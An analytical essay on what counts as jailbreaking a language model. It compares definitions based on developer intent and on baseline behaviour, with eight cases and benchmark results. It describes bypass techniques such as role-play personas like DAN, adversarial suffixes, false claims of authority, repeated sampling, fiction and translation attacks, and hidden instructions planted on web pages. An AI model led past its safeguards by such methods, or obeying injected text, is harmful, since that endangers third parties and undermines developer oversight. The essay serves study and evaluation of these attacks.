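# What counts as jailbreaking a language model, and how it differs from bugs, exploits and social engineering

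## How models come to refuse requests, and where the word "jailbreak" came from

Jailbreaking commonly means getting a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, past the safeguards its developer has put in place to stop certain uses. A jailbreak is the input or technique that does this. Beyond this general meaning, laboratories, security bodies and researchers use different definitions, so they can disagree about whether a particular case counts. Understanding their differences requires some knowledge of the safeguards. A safeguard can be the model's training, a separate program that reads its answers, a limit on who gets access, or monitoring of how people use the model.

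### From predicting text to refusing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts a very large body of internet text and books. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further for particular uses, such as answering questions.

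Pre-training doesn't teach a model to decline requests. If its training text covered burglary, it will likely continue a question about lockpicking with an explanation. In refusal training, the developer takes requests the model should decline, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to continue such requests with a refusal.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI systems that can call on outside tools, trains a model to refuse harmful requests using a small set of examples. It pairs each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with one of eight short refusals, adds 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, and trains the model on the whole collection three times. The harmless examples are presumably included because a model that saw only refusals would start refusing everything. Commercial developers use much more data.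 They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

Whether a model refuses a request is therefore a matter of probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a forbidden question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A user who asks 100 times then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer, and a user who asks 300 times has about a 95% chance.

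Whether a model refuses can also depend on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models a "refusal boundary", which meant complying fully or refusing outright depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests to o3, a model trained this way, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the wording resembled an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded more like the user meant to do it.

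For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the request to the answer. Each sample answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* · *s*. An answer that clearly breaks the content policy has *s* = 0, so its reward is zero. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is low. An answer that stays general, leaves out operational detail and points to a legitimate route can score well on both. In OpenAI's own controlled comparison, this training made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

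One side effect is that refusal has become a worse test of whether a safeguard held. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which looks at models after researchers have edited refusal out of their weights, uses a second model to sort answers into refusals and non-refusals. This second model is instructed to count any attempt to fulfil the request, even a partial one, as a non-refusal. It could therefore count the kind of cautious, general answer that GPT-5's training rewards as a non-refusal, even though nobody had bypassed a safeguard.

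### Filters and classifiers around the model

Developers also put checks outside the model. The crudest is a list of banned words. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. The developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

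The benefit of such checks has varied a great deal. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested three external filters against jailbreak prompts they had collected online. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. The best filter, OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered that rate by only 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1.

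Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 are a more elaborate design. Anthropic starts from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, generates artificial training examples from it, and trains classifiers on them. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. Anthropic then invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviours. A jailbreak that unlocks only one or a few is called narrow. To count as universal in this test, a technique had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in a set. In an estimated 3,000 hours of work, 183 people found none that did. The programmer Simon Willison, who has followed the project on his weblog, was disappointed with the target, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions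 would also have exposed a gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds probes, small detectors that read the model's internal state while it works.

In addition to using technical checks, OpenAI warns or suspends people who keep sending prompts that violate its policies, and may ban them, as Metz reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023).

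### The word before chatbots

The word "jailbreak" may come from Unix, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail". The iPhone made the word common. Apple restricted what software the phone would run, and in July 2007, soon after it went on sale, outside developers published a tool to lift the restriction. A phone jailbreak uses a flaw in the operating system to gain root access, the administrator-level control that Apple withholds from its customers, so that the phone can run programs Apple has not approved.

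Jailbreaking a phone was legally doubtful in the United States because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for an exemption and won it in July 2010. In its announcement, the group described jailbreaking as software modifications that "liberate iPhones and other handsets" to run applications from other sources, and said more than a million iPhone owners had done it. The Copyright Office accepted that modifying a phone's software purely to run independent programs was fair use.

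Ownership was central to the legal argument too. The EFF explained that a jailbreaker has, by definition, already bought an authorised copy of Apple's software. Apple objected that unapproved programs could give these buyers a "degraded experience", but the official in charge of the decision concluded that the Act should not stop them from taking that risk.

### "Do Anything Now"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users immediately began sharing ways around its refusals. The activity had no settled name. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were doing it in December 2022 and January 2023 and asked what they called it. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming (a military and security term for playing the attacker to find weaknesses), four said prompt injection, and only two said jailbreaking. At least 18 other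 names came up, including alchemy and spellcasting.

Prompts called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, did the most to attach the phone term "jailbreak" to chatbots. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, traced them to an electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider. In December 2022, after about an hour and a half of testing, he published a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play an alter ego free of OpenAI's rules. Other users had been making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot, but he wanted a neutral one, and thought the restrictions were also blocking content that "probably shouldn't have been restricted". Dozens of people reworked the idea, and one later version threatened the character with death if it went back to following the rules. DAN was the best known of these prompts but not the earliest. According to an answer on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange,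 people were posting jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT's first day, and the idea of giving it a split personality was older than DAN.

Journalists compared the practice to jailbreaking a phone. Vice wrote that users were trying to jailbreak the chatbot "like you would an iPhone", and Metz called the term an homage to workarounds for such devices. By then a student, Alex Albert, was running a website where visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked.

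Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly because the people sharing them had tagged them as jailbreaks or posted them in places set aside for jailbreaks. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 as jailbreak or ordinary prompts and agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that jailbreaks were easy to recognise in 2023, when a typical one was a long text wrapped around a forbidden question. The five most effective prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days. A ChatGPT update in November 2023 reduced the success rate of about 70% of the prompts to below 10%, but rewording a tenth of the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% back to 85.7%.

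### What the borrowed word gets wrong

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, and people use it on OpenAI's terms. The EFF's argument for iPhone jailbreaking, which relied on the user having bought the device, therefore doesn't apply. The risk also falls on different people. An iPhone owner who installed a bad program mostly endangered their own phone, but a model's refusal to help with a weapon or a fraud protects third parties.

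Jailbreaking a model also works differently from jailbreaking a phone. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) traces the word "jailbreak" to bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions to gain "elevated privileges", which on a phone means root access. A role-play prompt gives the user no comparable control over the computer that runs the model. The prompt doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation starts with all the safeguards in place.

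A forum post called *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT* objects to the word for a different reason. Its author complains that the word suggests a true character is locked inside the chatbot and the right prompt lets it out. In the author's view, a model is a large set of patterns from human writing, capable of both kind and hateful text, and training has only made the careful assistant the easiest pattern to reach. A prompt that brings out a different pattern produces another character, which is no truer than the assistant. Readers replied that they had always taken "jailbreak" in the phone sense, which doesn't imply a trapped character, and that seems right as a point about usage. The author answered that even the phone sense fails, because the prompt changes nothing in the model and nothing in it was ever locked.

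That answer holds for prompts but not for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user who retrains such a model has their own copy, as the iPhone owner did, and changes it permanently.

### Neighbouring terms, and eight cases

Several older security terms overlap with "jailbreak". A bug is a fault that makes software behave differently from how its makers specified or intended. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a system's security, and an exploit is the input, code or procedure that uses it. In the phone case, the flaw in Apple's operating system was the vulnerability, and the jailbreaking tool contained the exploit. Social engineering means manipulating people, rather than machines, into giving access, information or help that they should withhold, as when a caller poses as the IT department to get a password.

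Prompt injection is a newer attack on an application, in which the model treats untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, as instructions. Capability gain, or uplift, is how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than other available tools allow.

The following eight cases lie in the territory that these terms share, and the definitions in use disagree on them.

1. A user asks a chatbot to play a character without rules, and the character answers a request that the chatbot would otherwise refuse.
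2. A user adds to a forbidden request a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader, which a program has generated because it makes the model more likely to comply.
3. A user falsely claims to be a doctor, a police officer or an employee of the developer, and the model gives an answer that it would not give to others.
4. A user makes a plain request, stating a forbidden question directly with no wording added to get past a safeguard, and the model answers.
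5. A user sends the same forbidden question again and again until one answer slips through.
6. A user asks a model to "fix this code", an ordinary task that passes the filter, and gets help close to what the model refuses when someone asks for a security review.
7. A web page contains a hidden instruction, and an AI assistant that reads the page for its user carries it out.
8. Someone downloads an openly released model and retrains it until it stops refusing.

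Most of these have well-known examples. Willison tried a machine-made string on ChatGPT in July 2023, and it worked as its inventors had described. "Fix this code" was at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026. Metz reported a milder example similar to the web-page case. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, added false details about himself to his own page in white text on a white background, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot later repeated one of them as fact.

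Papers disagree about whether even a plain request can be a jailbreak, though it looks like the simplest of the eight. Shen and colleagues define jailbreak prompts as ones that people deliberately craft to bypass safeguards. They also report that Dolly, an early open-source model, gave forbidden answers at a mean rate of 0.857 "even without jailbreak prompts". *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a malicious question as a jailbreak prompt even without any crafted wrapping. By that definition, each of the plain questions Dolly answered would be a jailbreak prompt.

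## The first definition: behaviour the developer did not intend

The most familiar definition of a jailbreak depends on what the developer intended. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking?* (2026), an introduction for data professionals, describes it as getting an AI system to produce "outputs its designers intended to prevent". Under this definition, a user jailbreaks a model by deliberately getting an answer that the developer meant it to withhold.

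The main argument for this definition is that developers restrict their models for many reasons besides danger. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists among its goals both preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A definition based on danger alone would exclude a user who tricks a chatbot into writing something that merely embarrasses its maker, even though that user has got past a safeguard.

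The definition also covers jailbreaks that produce harmless content. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether jailbroken answers are any good. Because this is hard to check for bomb instructions, the researchers made models refuse questions on easily checked subjects such as maths and biology, then attacked those models with eight existing jailbreaks. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on maths. The maths answers were harmless, and were forbidden only because the researchers had chosen to forbid them. It would still be odd to deny that these were jailbreaks, since well-known jailbreaking techniques had defeated a safeguard.

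### Three wordings

Shen and colleagues use a narrower definition. A jailbreak prompt must be crafted to get past a safeguard, and it must draw out harmful content that "violates the usage policy set by the LLM vendor". Taken strictly, this definition excludes the maths answers, because they harm no one.

*LLM Jailbreak* is an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains for security professionals. It defines the technique as getting a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safeguards, so that it produces "outputs the model is intended to withhold". The maths answers do count under this definition. MITRE also includes retraining a model to refuse less, editing its weights, and removing the filters around it. The entry doesn't specify whose intention matters.

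The most formal version comes from Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*. They consider an application that uses a model *M* for some task *T*. The application's developer writes a prompt *p*, the user supplies an input *x*, and the model receives the two joined together. When the model does what the developer wanted, its output is

*y*<sub>T</sub> = *M*(*p* · *x*),

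where the dot means joining the texts. An attack is a "malicious and deliberate misalignment" of the model with respect to the developer, and misalignment means that the system doesn't follow the developer's intent. A jailbreak is an attack that works by supplying malicious text, *x*<sub>m</sub>, in the hope that the model will carry out some other task *T*′.

Rao and colleagues give the example of a translation service whose prompt tells the model to translate English sentences into Spanish. A user types a sentence asking for the word "Hello" in Hindi. The correct output is a Spanish translation of the whole request. If the model produces Hindi instead, they count it as jailbroken, whether or not the Hindi is correct. This definition is far broader than the one Shen and colleagues use, because no company's content policy forbids Hindi.

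Rao and colleagues also distinguish between a model abandoning its task and an attacker getting what they wanted. Human annotators judged 800 attacks on four models. OPT, an openly released model from Meta, abandoned its task in 58% of cases but gave the attacker the desired result in only 11%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 34% and 18%. If a jailbreak is any behaviour the developer did not intend, the first figure is the relevant one, and OPT was the most jailbroken of the four even though attackers got what they wanted from it least often. Some of its failures may have been ordinary incompetence, since a weak model can get a translation wrong without being attacked.

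*Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak* (2024) separately scores whether an answer violates a safeguard, how informative it is and how truthful it is, and argues against a single yes-or-no verdict. Only the first score concerns the developer's intention, so a user who gets past a refusal and receives nonsense has still jailbroken the model under this definition.

### Policy, refusal and filter

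Applying any of these wordings requires finding out what the developer intended. The obvious sources are the developer's written policy, the refusals it trained into the model, and the filter it runs around the model. These can conflict on the same request.

Shen and colleagues tested models on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed in 2023, including political lobbying. One question asked for a series of automated campaign emails addressing the concerns of different demographic groups. The written policy prohibited this, but GPT-3.5 answered in detail without a jailbreak prompt. It answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions asked this way, and GPT-4 answered 97.3%. OpenAI's moderation tool, a filter meant to check answers against the usage policy, didn't reduce GPT-3.5's rate.

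So the policy prohibited the emails, but the model and the filter let them through. If the policy expresses OpenAI's intention, anyone who typed the question got an output that OpenAI meant to withhold. If the trained refusals or the filter express it, there was no restriction to jailbreak. When Shen and colleagues put the email question inside one of their jailbreak prompts, GPT-3.5 declined, because the prompt had given it a character with no interest in email campaigns. Across all the lobbying questions, the average success rate for getting prohibited answers from GPT-3.5 was 96.7% when the questions were asked directly and 89.6% with jailbreak prompts.

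A filter can also be stricter than the policy. In a 2026 post on the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that it would prefer to allow many of the requests that fall into its safety margin. Someone who rewords such a request until it passes has bypassed the filter but obtained nothing that Anthropic wanted to withhold. Anthropic's definition sensibly excludes this case, because it describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting that bypass a model's safeguards and so unblock behaviour the company seeks to prevent.

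None of the three sources is satisfactory alone. A policy can prohibit things that the developer makes no effort to stop. Treating refusals as the developer's intention is worse, because it counts every training mistake as intended, such as a model wrongly refusing to explain how to kill a computer process. Treating filters this way would likewise count their false alarms as intended. A reasonable fix is to require both that the developer wants to withhold the output and that some working safeguard would normally have stopped it. This test excludes the lobbying emails and the harmless request in the safety margin. Its second half depends on what the model does when somebody asks plainly, which is the starting point of the second definition.

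### Whose intention counts

Many people use a model through another company's product, so the developer that trained it, the business that deploys it and the user may all want different things. Rao and colleagues define jailbreaking by what the business intends, since their "developer" is whoever built the application. They also allow for several developers in succession, each adding prompts to what the previous one built. Shen and colleagues define it by the usage policy of the company that supplies the model. A customer who persuades an airline's chatbot to write a sonnet has jailbroken it by Rao and colleagues' definition if the customer acted maliciously. It isn't a jailbreak by Shen and colleagues' definition, because no usage policy forbids sonnets.

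OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" for the model to follow when instructions conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* summarises the order in the 2024 edition as the platform (OpenAI), the "developer" (here again, the business building on the model), the user and finally tools, such as a web search that returns text to the model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, highlighted the rule that the business's message takes precedence over the user's when the two conflict.

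One could define a jailbreak as any input that lets a lower-ranked party override a higher-ranked one. The business could then be the jailbreaker. It would override OpenAI if it wrote hidden instructions that got the model to produce content OpenAI prohibits, even if its customers received that content just by asking for it plainly. Under Rao and colleagues' formalism, the model has behaved as intended, because the hidden instructions are *p*, the text that determines what the model is supposed to do. This seems to be a gap in the formalism, although it was designed to study attacks by users, not by application builders.

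It is still unclear how far down the ranking the word "jailbreak" should apply. Few people would use it for the sonnet. People tend to reserve it for getting past limits set by the company that made the model, and perhaps limits that other businesses set to protect something important, such as a bank's customer records.

The user's intention matters as well. Shen and colleagues require that somebody designed the prompt to get past a safeguard, and Rao and colleagues require malice. A novelist who accidentally gets forbidden content while drafting a scene has gone against the developer's wishes as much as an attacker would, but hasn't jailbroken the model by either definition. Requiring malice seems too strict, though, since it could exclude even the first DAN prompt, whose inventor apparently meant no harm.

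### The same act at two companies

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. Attackers often try to get a chatbot to print these instructions. Rao and colleagues list this under "information leakage", and MITRE includes discovering information about the system among the purposes of a jailbreak.

Anthropic says that techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt are not a cybersecurity risk, that it does "not intend to prevent these types of interactions", and that it publishes the prompts itself. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that OpenAI doesn't publish its system instructions, partly because of concerns about security and misuse. If OpenAI also intends its models to keep those instructions secret, then under this definition extracting a system prompt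 is a jailbreak with ChatGPT but not with Claude.

The OpenAI side of this comparison is less certain, because UCSF's account is second-hand and a company can decline to publish a text without training its model to conceal it. But the general point holds if any company intends its model to conceal such a text. The verdict could even vary within one company's products, since a business that builds on Claude may want its own instructions kept private.

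Whether this is a defect depends on what the definition is used for. A developer's security team wants to know whether its own product gave out something it shouldn't have, so the developer's intention is the right standard. The definition is a problem for comparing the safety of different models, because nobody can jailbreak a model whose developer forbids nothing. Even Dolly, which answered most forbidden questions, could have a perfect record. A company could also reduce its number of jailbreaks by deleting a line from its policy, without changing the model.

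### Forbidding the word "purple"

This definition depends heavily on what the developer means to forbid. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried to find out how much of the trouble with jailbreaks comes from failing to specify this properly. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*.

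They divide a defence into two stages. The developer first defines which outputs are unsafe, then enforces that definition by training the model, checking its inputs or checking its outputs. Call the set of truly unsafe outputs *D*\* and the developer's approximation *D̂*. An attack can succeed because the definition is wrong and the output is in *D*\* but not in *D̂*, or because enforcement fails and the system produces an output in *D̂*.

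To study enforcement alone, Kim and colleagues defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". The definition being enforced is therefore exactly the intended one (*D̂* = *D*\*). They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to bring up the word, and used them to train and test three small open models, each with about 7 billion weights. Before any defence was applied, the models avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of answers.

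With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided "purple" on every test question. Asked what colour red and blue make, one answered with a colour "intermediate between the two". The researchers then used a program to search for strings of characters that, when added to a question, made the model output the word. With these strings added, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of such strings gave complete protection against new strings made for the earlier version of the model. But when the program searched again using the retrained models, they avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time.

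Checks on the input did little better. Kim and colleagues tried rewording each question before the model saw it, showing the model examples of refusals, and rejecting text that looked statistically unnatural. Attacks designed against each check reduced the defence's success rate to between 0% and 37.5%. The attackers in these experiments had full access to the models' weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have, and the models were weak by current standards. The results show that a perfectly clear rule isn't enough to make training reliable, but they don't show how often such attacks would work on a commercial system today.

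A check on the output, however, enforces the purple rule perfectly, because it blocks any answer that contains the word. Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to DecodingTrust, a public test that uses an automatic scorer to decide whether an answer is toxic. When they used that scorer as a filter, measured toxicity fell to zero for every model, including GPT-4, which had started at 41%. This was inevitable, since the same program was both filtering the answers and grading them. They concluded that such tests measure how well a system enforces the scorer's definition, but not whether the definition is any good.

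Some definitions of unsafe output are clearly inaccurate. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to filter answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers as harmful. They conclude that many of the meaningful improvements in security will come from better definitions, which researchers have neglected.

### Is the definition really the hard part?

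The experiment supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Output filtering worked because a program can find the word "purple" without making mistakes. No program can find "help with building a weapon" in the same way, so the filter has to be another model, which people can also fool. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and the attack text sometimes jailbroke GPT-4 itself. Its verdicts matched their simple automatic checks for only about 61% of outputs. When a filter for a realistic rule makes a mistake, it is therefore hard to tell whether the definition is bad or the filter is enforcing a good definition badly.

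Even the purple rule can fail to capture what a developer intends. The model that described a colour between red and blue obeyed the rule, but if the developer had banned the word to keep the colour secret, that answer would have revealed it. Kim and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stipulating that only the string matters. A real developer cares about what the string conveys, so the written rule is likely to differ from the intention behind it.

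Another objection is that nobody can tell whether an output is harmful without knowing the question. A "yes" might confirm a dinner booking or the design of a bomb. Kim and colleagues accept that an answer's safety can depend on the question, but restrict their study to outputs that are harmful whatever the question was. Other researchers have judges read the question and answer together. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) includes the instructions for one such judge, from the test set JailbreakBench. The judge must call an answer safe if the request was harmless or the answer is irrelevant to it. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) likewise holds that a harmful answer isn't a successful jailbreak if it strays too far from what the attacker asked.

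Judges still make basic mistakes even when they have both texts. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives the example of a request for help with secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's devices. The model instead discussed how to investigate a compromised wallet, and the judge scored this as a successful jailbreak. This supports Kim and colleagues, since researchers were still trying to define a forbidden answer in late 2026.

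But some of the relevant context isn't in the conversation. Anthropic says that for tasks such as developing exploits, the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A hired security tester and a thief could send the same request and receive the same code, so the developer can't distinguish them by listing unsafe outputs, or even unsafe pairs of requests and outputs. The developer's definition of forbidden behaviour also has to depend on who the user is, which the developer often can't verify.

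Anthropic blocks such work for everyone until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. The classifier can apply this rule to text, but the rule also turns away testers the company would be willing to help. Kim and colleagues are right that better definitions would improve security. For uses like these, though, the developer may know exactly what it wants to forbid and still lack the information to enforce it.

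### Verdicts on the eight cases

Under the first definition, a jailbreak is a deliberate act that gets a model to do something its developer intends it not to do. This definition classifies the eight cases as follows.

1. The character without rules is a jailbreak. The user invents the character to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.
2. The machine-made string is a jailbreak too, and MITRE lists such strings among the methods. It makes no difference that the text is meaningless to a human reader.
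3. The false claim to be a doctor divides the readings. If the developer trained the model to answer anyone who says they are a doctor, no trained refusal has failed. But the developer presumably meant the answer for real doctors, so the liar has gone against its intention.
4. The plain request may produce an answer that the policy forbids, but the user has done nothing to get around a safeguard. It isn't a jailbreak for Shen and colleagues or, most naturally, for MITRE. Rao and colleagues' wording could include it if the user was acting maliciously.
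5. Asking again and again is a jailbreak if the user persists in order to get past the refusals, since those refusals show what the developer wants to withhold. Shen and colleagues' wording fits poorly, because nobody has designed a special prompt.
6. "Fix this code" depends on what the model gives back. Anthropic's published lists treat fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as harmless, but it aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find.
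7. The hidden instruction on a web page is a jailbreak for Rao and colleagues, who allow the malicious text to come from anyone. It also breaches OpenAI's 2024 rules, by which a model should treat instructions in such text as information. For Shen and colleagues it counts only if the assistant produces harmful content that the usage policy forbids, which forwarding a private email might not be.
8. Retraining an open model is a jailbreak for MITRE, and falls outside the other two wordings, which cover only text given to the model. Even with MITRE's wording, the verdict depends on the developer. One that released its model for people to modify as they liked may have had no objection to their removing the refusals.

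## The second definition: behaviour the model does not produce on its own

If a model declines a plain request but complies when the user asks for the same thing in another way, the second definition counts the change as a jailbreak. A tester can check this by running the model on both inputs, without asking what the developer wanted.

*Don't Listen To Me* describes the comparison using two pieces of text. The query *q* asks for something the model's restrictions should make it withhold, and the jailbreak prompt *p* is what the user adds to evade those restrictions. In the paper's example, ChatGPT refuses to give a way past a firewall, but answers when the same request follows a prompt telling it to act without restrictions. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, has a similar definition. The attacker wants an on-topic answer to a prompt *P* that the model was trained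 to refuse, and submits a modified prompt *P*′ to get it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also say that attackers typically jailbreak a model by modifying its prompt.

None of these three definitions describes the withheld behaviour as something the model doesn't do "spontaneously". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, referring to obtaining responses that a model "would otherwise refuse". That wording is more accurate, since a chatbot produces nothing until it receives input.

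*A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* counts even a bare malicious question as a jailbreak prompt, so it doesn't require a second input. It calls attacks that add a jailbreak template intentional and those without one unintentional. Measuring both is useful because it showed that GPT-4 resisted the templates better than GPT-3.5 did but was not markedly better at refusing the bare questions. But if both are called jailbreaks, the word no longer distinguishes a model that people can trick from one that answers without being tricked.

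It isn't always obvious which request is the plain one. The same paper describes a prompt that a model refuses in English and answers in Spanish. The Spanish version is the altered request for an English speaker who translates the prompt to get an answer, but the plain one for someone who speaks only Spanish. In OpenAI's pyrotechnics example, too, neither the engineering wording nor the more suspicious one is obviously the standard way to ask.

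### The condition in symbols

Let *B* be the behaviour in question, *q* the plain request and *q*′ the altered one. The alteration is a jailbreak if

P(*B* | *q*) ≤ *ε* and P(*B* | *q*′) ≥ *δ*,

where *ε* is a low threshold and *δ* a higher one. Suppose a tester sets *ε* at 1% and *δ* at 50%. An alteration that raises the chance of an answer from 0.1% to 60% is then a jailbreak. One that raises it from 30% to 90% isn't, because the model was already answering the plain request nearly a third of the time. One that raises it from 0.1% to 10% isn't either, although the chance is a hundred times higher and an attacker would need only about ten tries on average. Any choice of thresholds produces awkward cases like these, so it is more informative to report both probabilities than a verdict.

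*B* also has to be the same behaviour in both halves of the condition. Otherwise a user could "jailbreak" a model by replacing a question about burglary with one about the history of locks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, handle this by treating an attack as a transformation of *P* into *P*′ and having the judge assess the response against the original *P*. They include the unaltered prompt as a special case, which lets the same formula give the baseline, but under the second definition that case can't be a jailbreak.

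Nguyen and colleagues' experiment illustrates why the baseline matters. They put 50 harmful requests to three small open models, first plainly and then with eight kinds of attack. Another model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the responses were specific and convincing answers. The table gives the percentage of requests for which it found such an answer.

| How the request was made | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
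| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Persuasive rewording | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Prompt found by genetic search | 0 | 64 | 46 |
| Repeated rephrasing | 0 | 64 | 4 |
| Examples of harmful answers placed first | 0 | 44 | 2 |
| Machine-made string added | 18 | 34 | 28 |
| Prompt refined by another model | 8 | 34 | 20 |
| Fiction within fiction | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Translation into less common languages | 2 | 6 | 0 |

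The fiction attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 and Vicuna. But Llama 2 answered none of the plain requests, so the attack accounts for its whole 30% success rate, whereas Vicuna answered 24% of them. Vicuna was less likely to give a harmful answer under the translation attack than when asked plainly. In 31 of the 50 final Vicuna responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. Under a cruder judge that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, translation ranked first, with an average success rate of 96.0% across the three models.

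These comparisons aren't exact. Some attacks got several tries per request (persuasion got five), and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

### How often does one ask?

Because refusal is a matter of probability, even a rare answer becomes likely with enough attempts. If a model answers the plain request once in 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one answer in 1,000 is

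1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

Whether the model produces the behaviour on its own therefore depends on how many times someone asks. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal and record that the model withholds the behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2. They sent each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, at the software's default randomness setting. The crude judge classified at least one answer as a success for every request, and Qwen3-30B did so for half of them. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of about 0.7% would be enough to produce Qwen3-30B's result. They conclude that safety training may suppress unsafe answers without eliminating them.

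The true share could be lower than half, because repetition also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly accepted one refusal in 200 would record a false success for about 39% of requests after 100 attempts each. Some of the responses in the experiment were incoherent or off topic.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three attempts per prompt. Part of the variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of 1.0, responses flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 19.4%. At zero, which is meant to remove the randomness, the rate was still 7.8%.

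An attacker who can change the model's temperature can also do that instead of rewording the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues count changes to a model's settings as jailbreak attacks, alongside changes to the prompt. In their test, raising the temperature barely affected the average success rate of a single attempt, except at the highest settings, but it made the chance of success vary much more between requests. This presumably left more requests with a small chance of success, which an attacker could exploit by asking repeatedly.

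The condition can account for repetition if it specifies the number of attempts. A tester could compare 1,000 attempts at the plain request with 1,000 attempts at the altered one. Asking repeatedly is then part of the baseline and can't itself be a jailbreak. Repetition can be a jailbreak if the tester instead compares one plain attempt with whatever the attacker does, including asking 1,000 times. The first comparison is better for studying the effect of a particular wording, while the second is closer to what a developer worried about a persistent attacker needs to know.

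### Predicting rare answers

A developer may face the same problem without a persistent attacker. If a million people each ask a question once, and the model answers one time in 1,000, about 1,000 of them will get an answer. None of them has jailbroken the model, because nobody has altered anything, but a test of a few hundred questions could easily have missed the problem.

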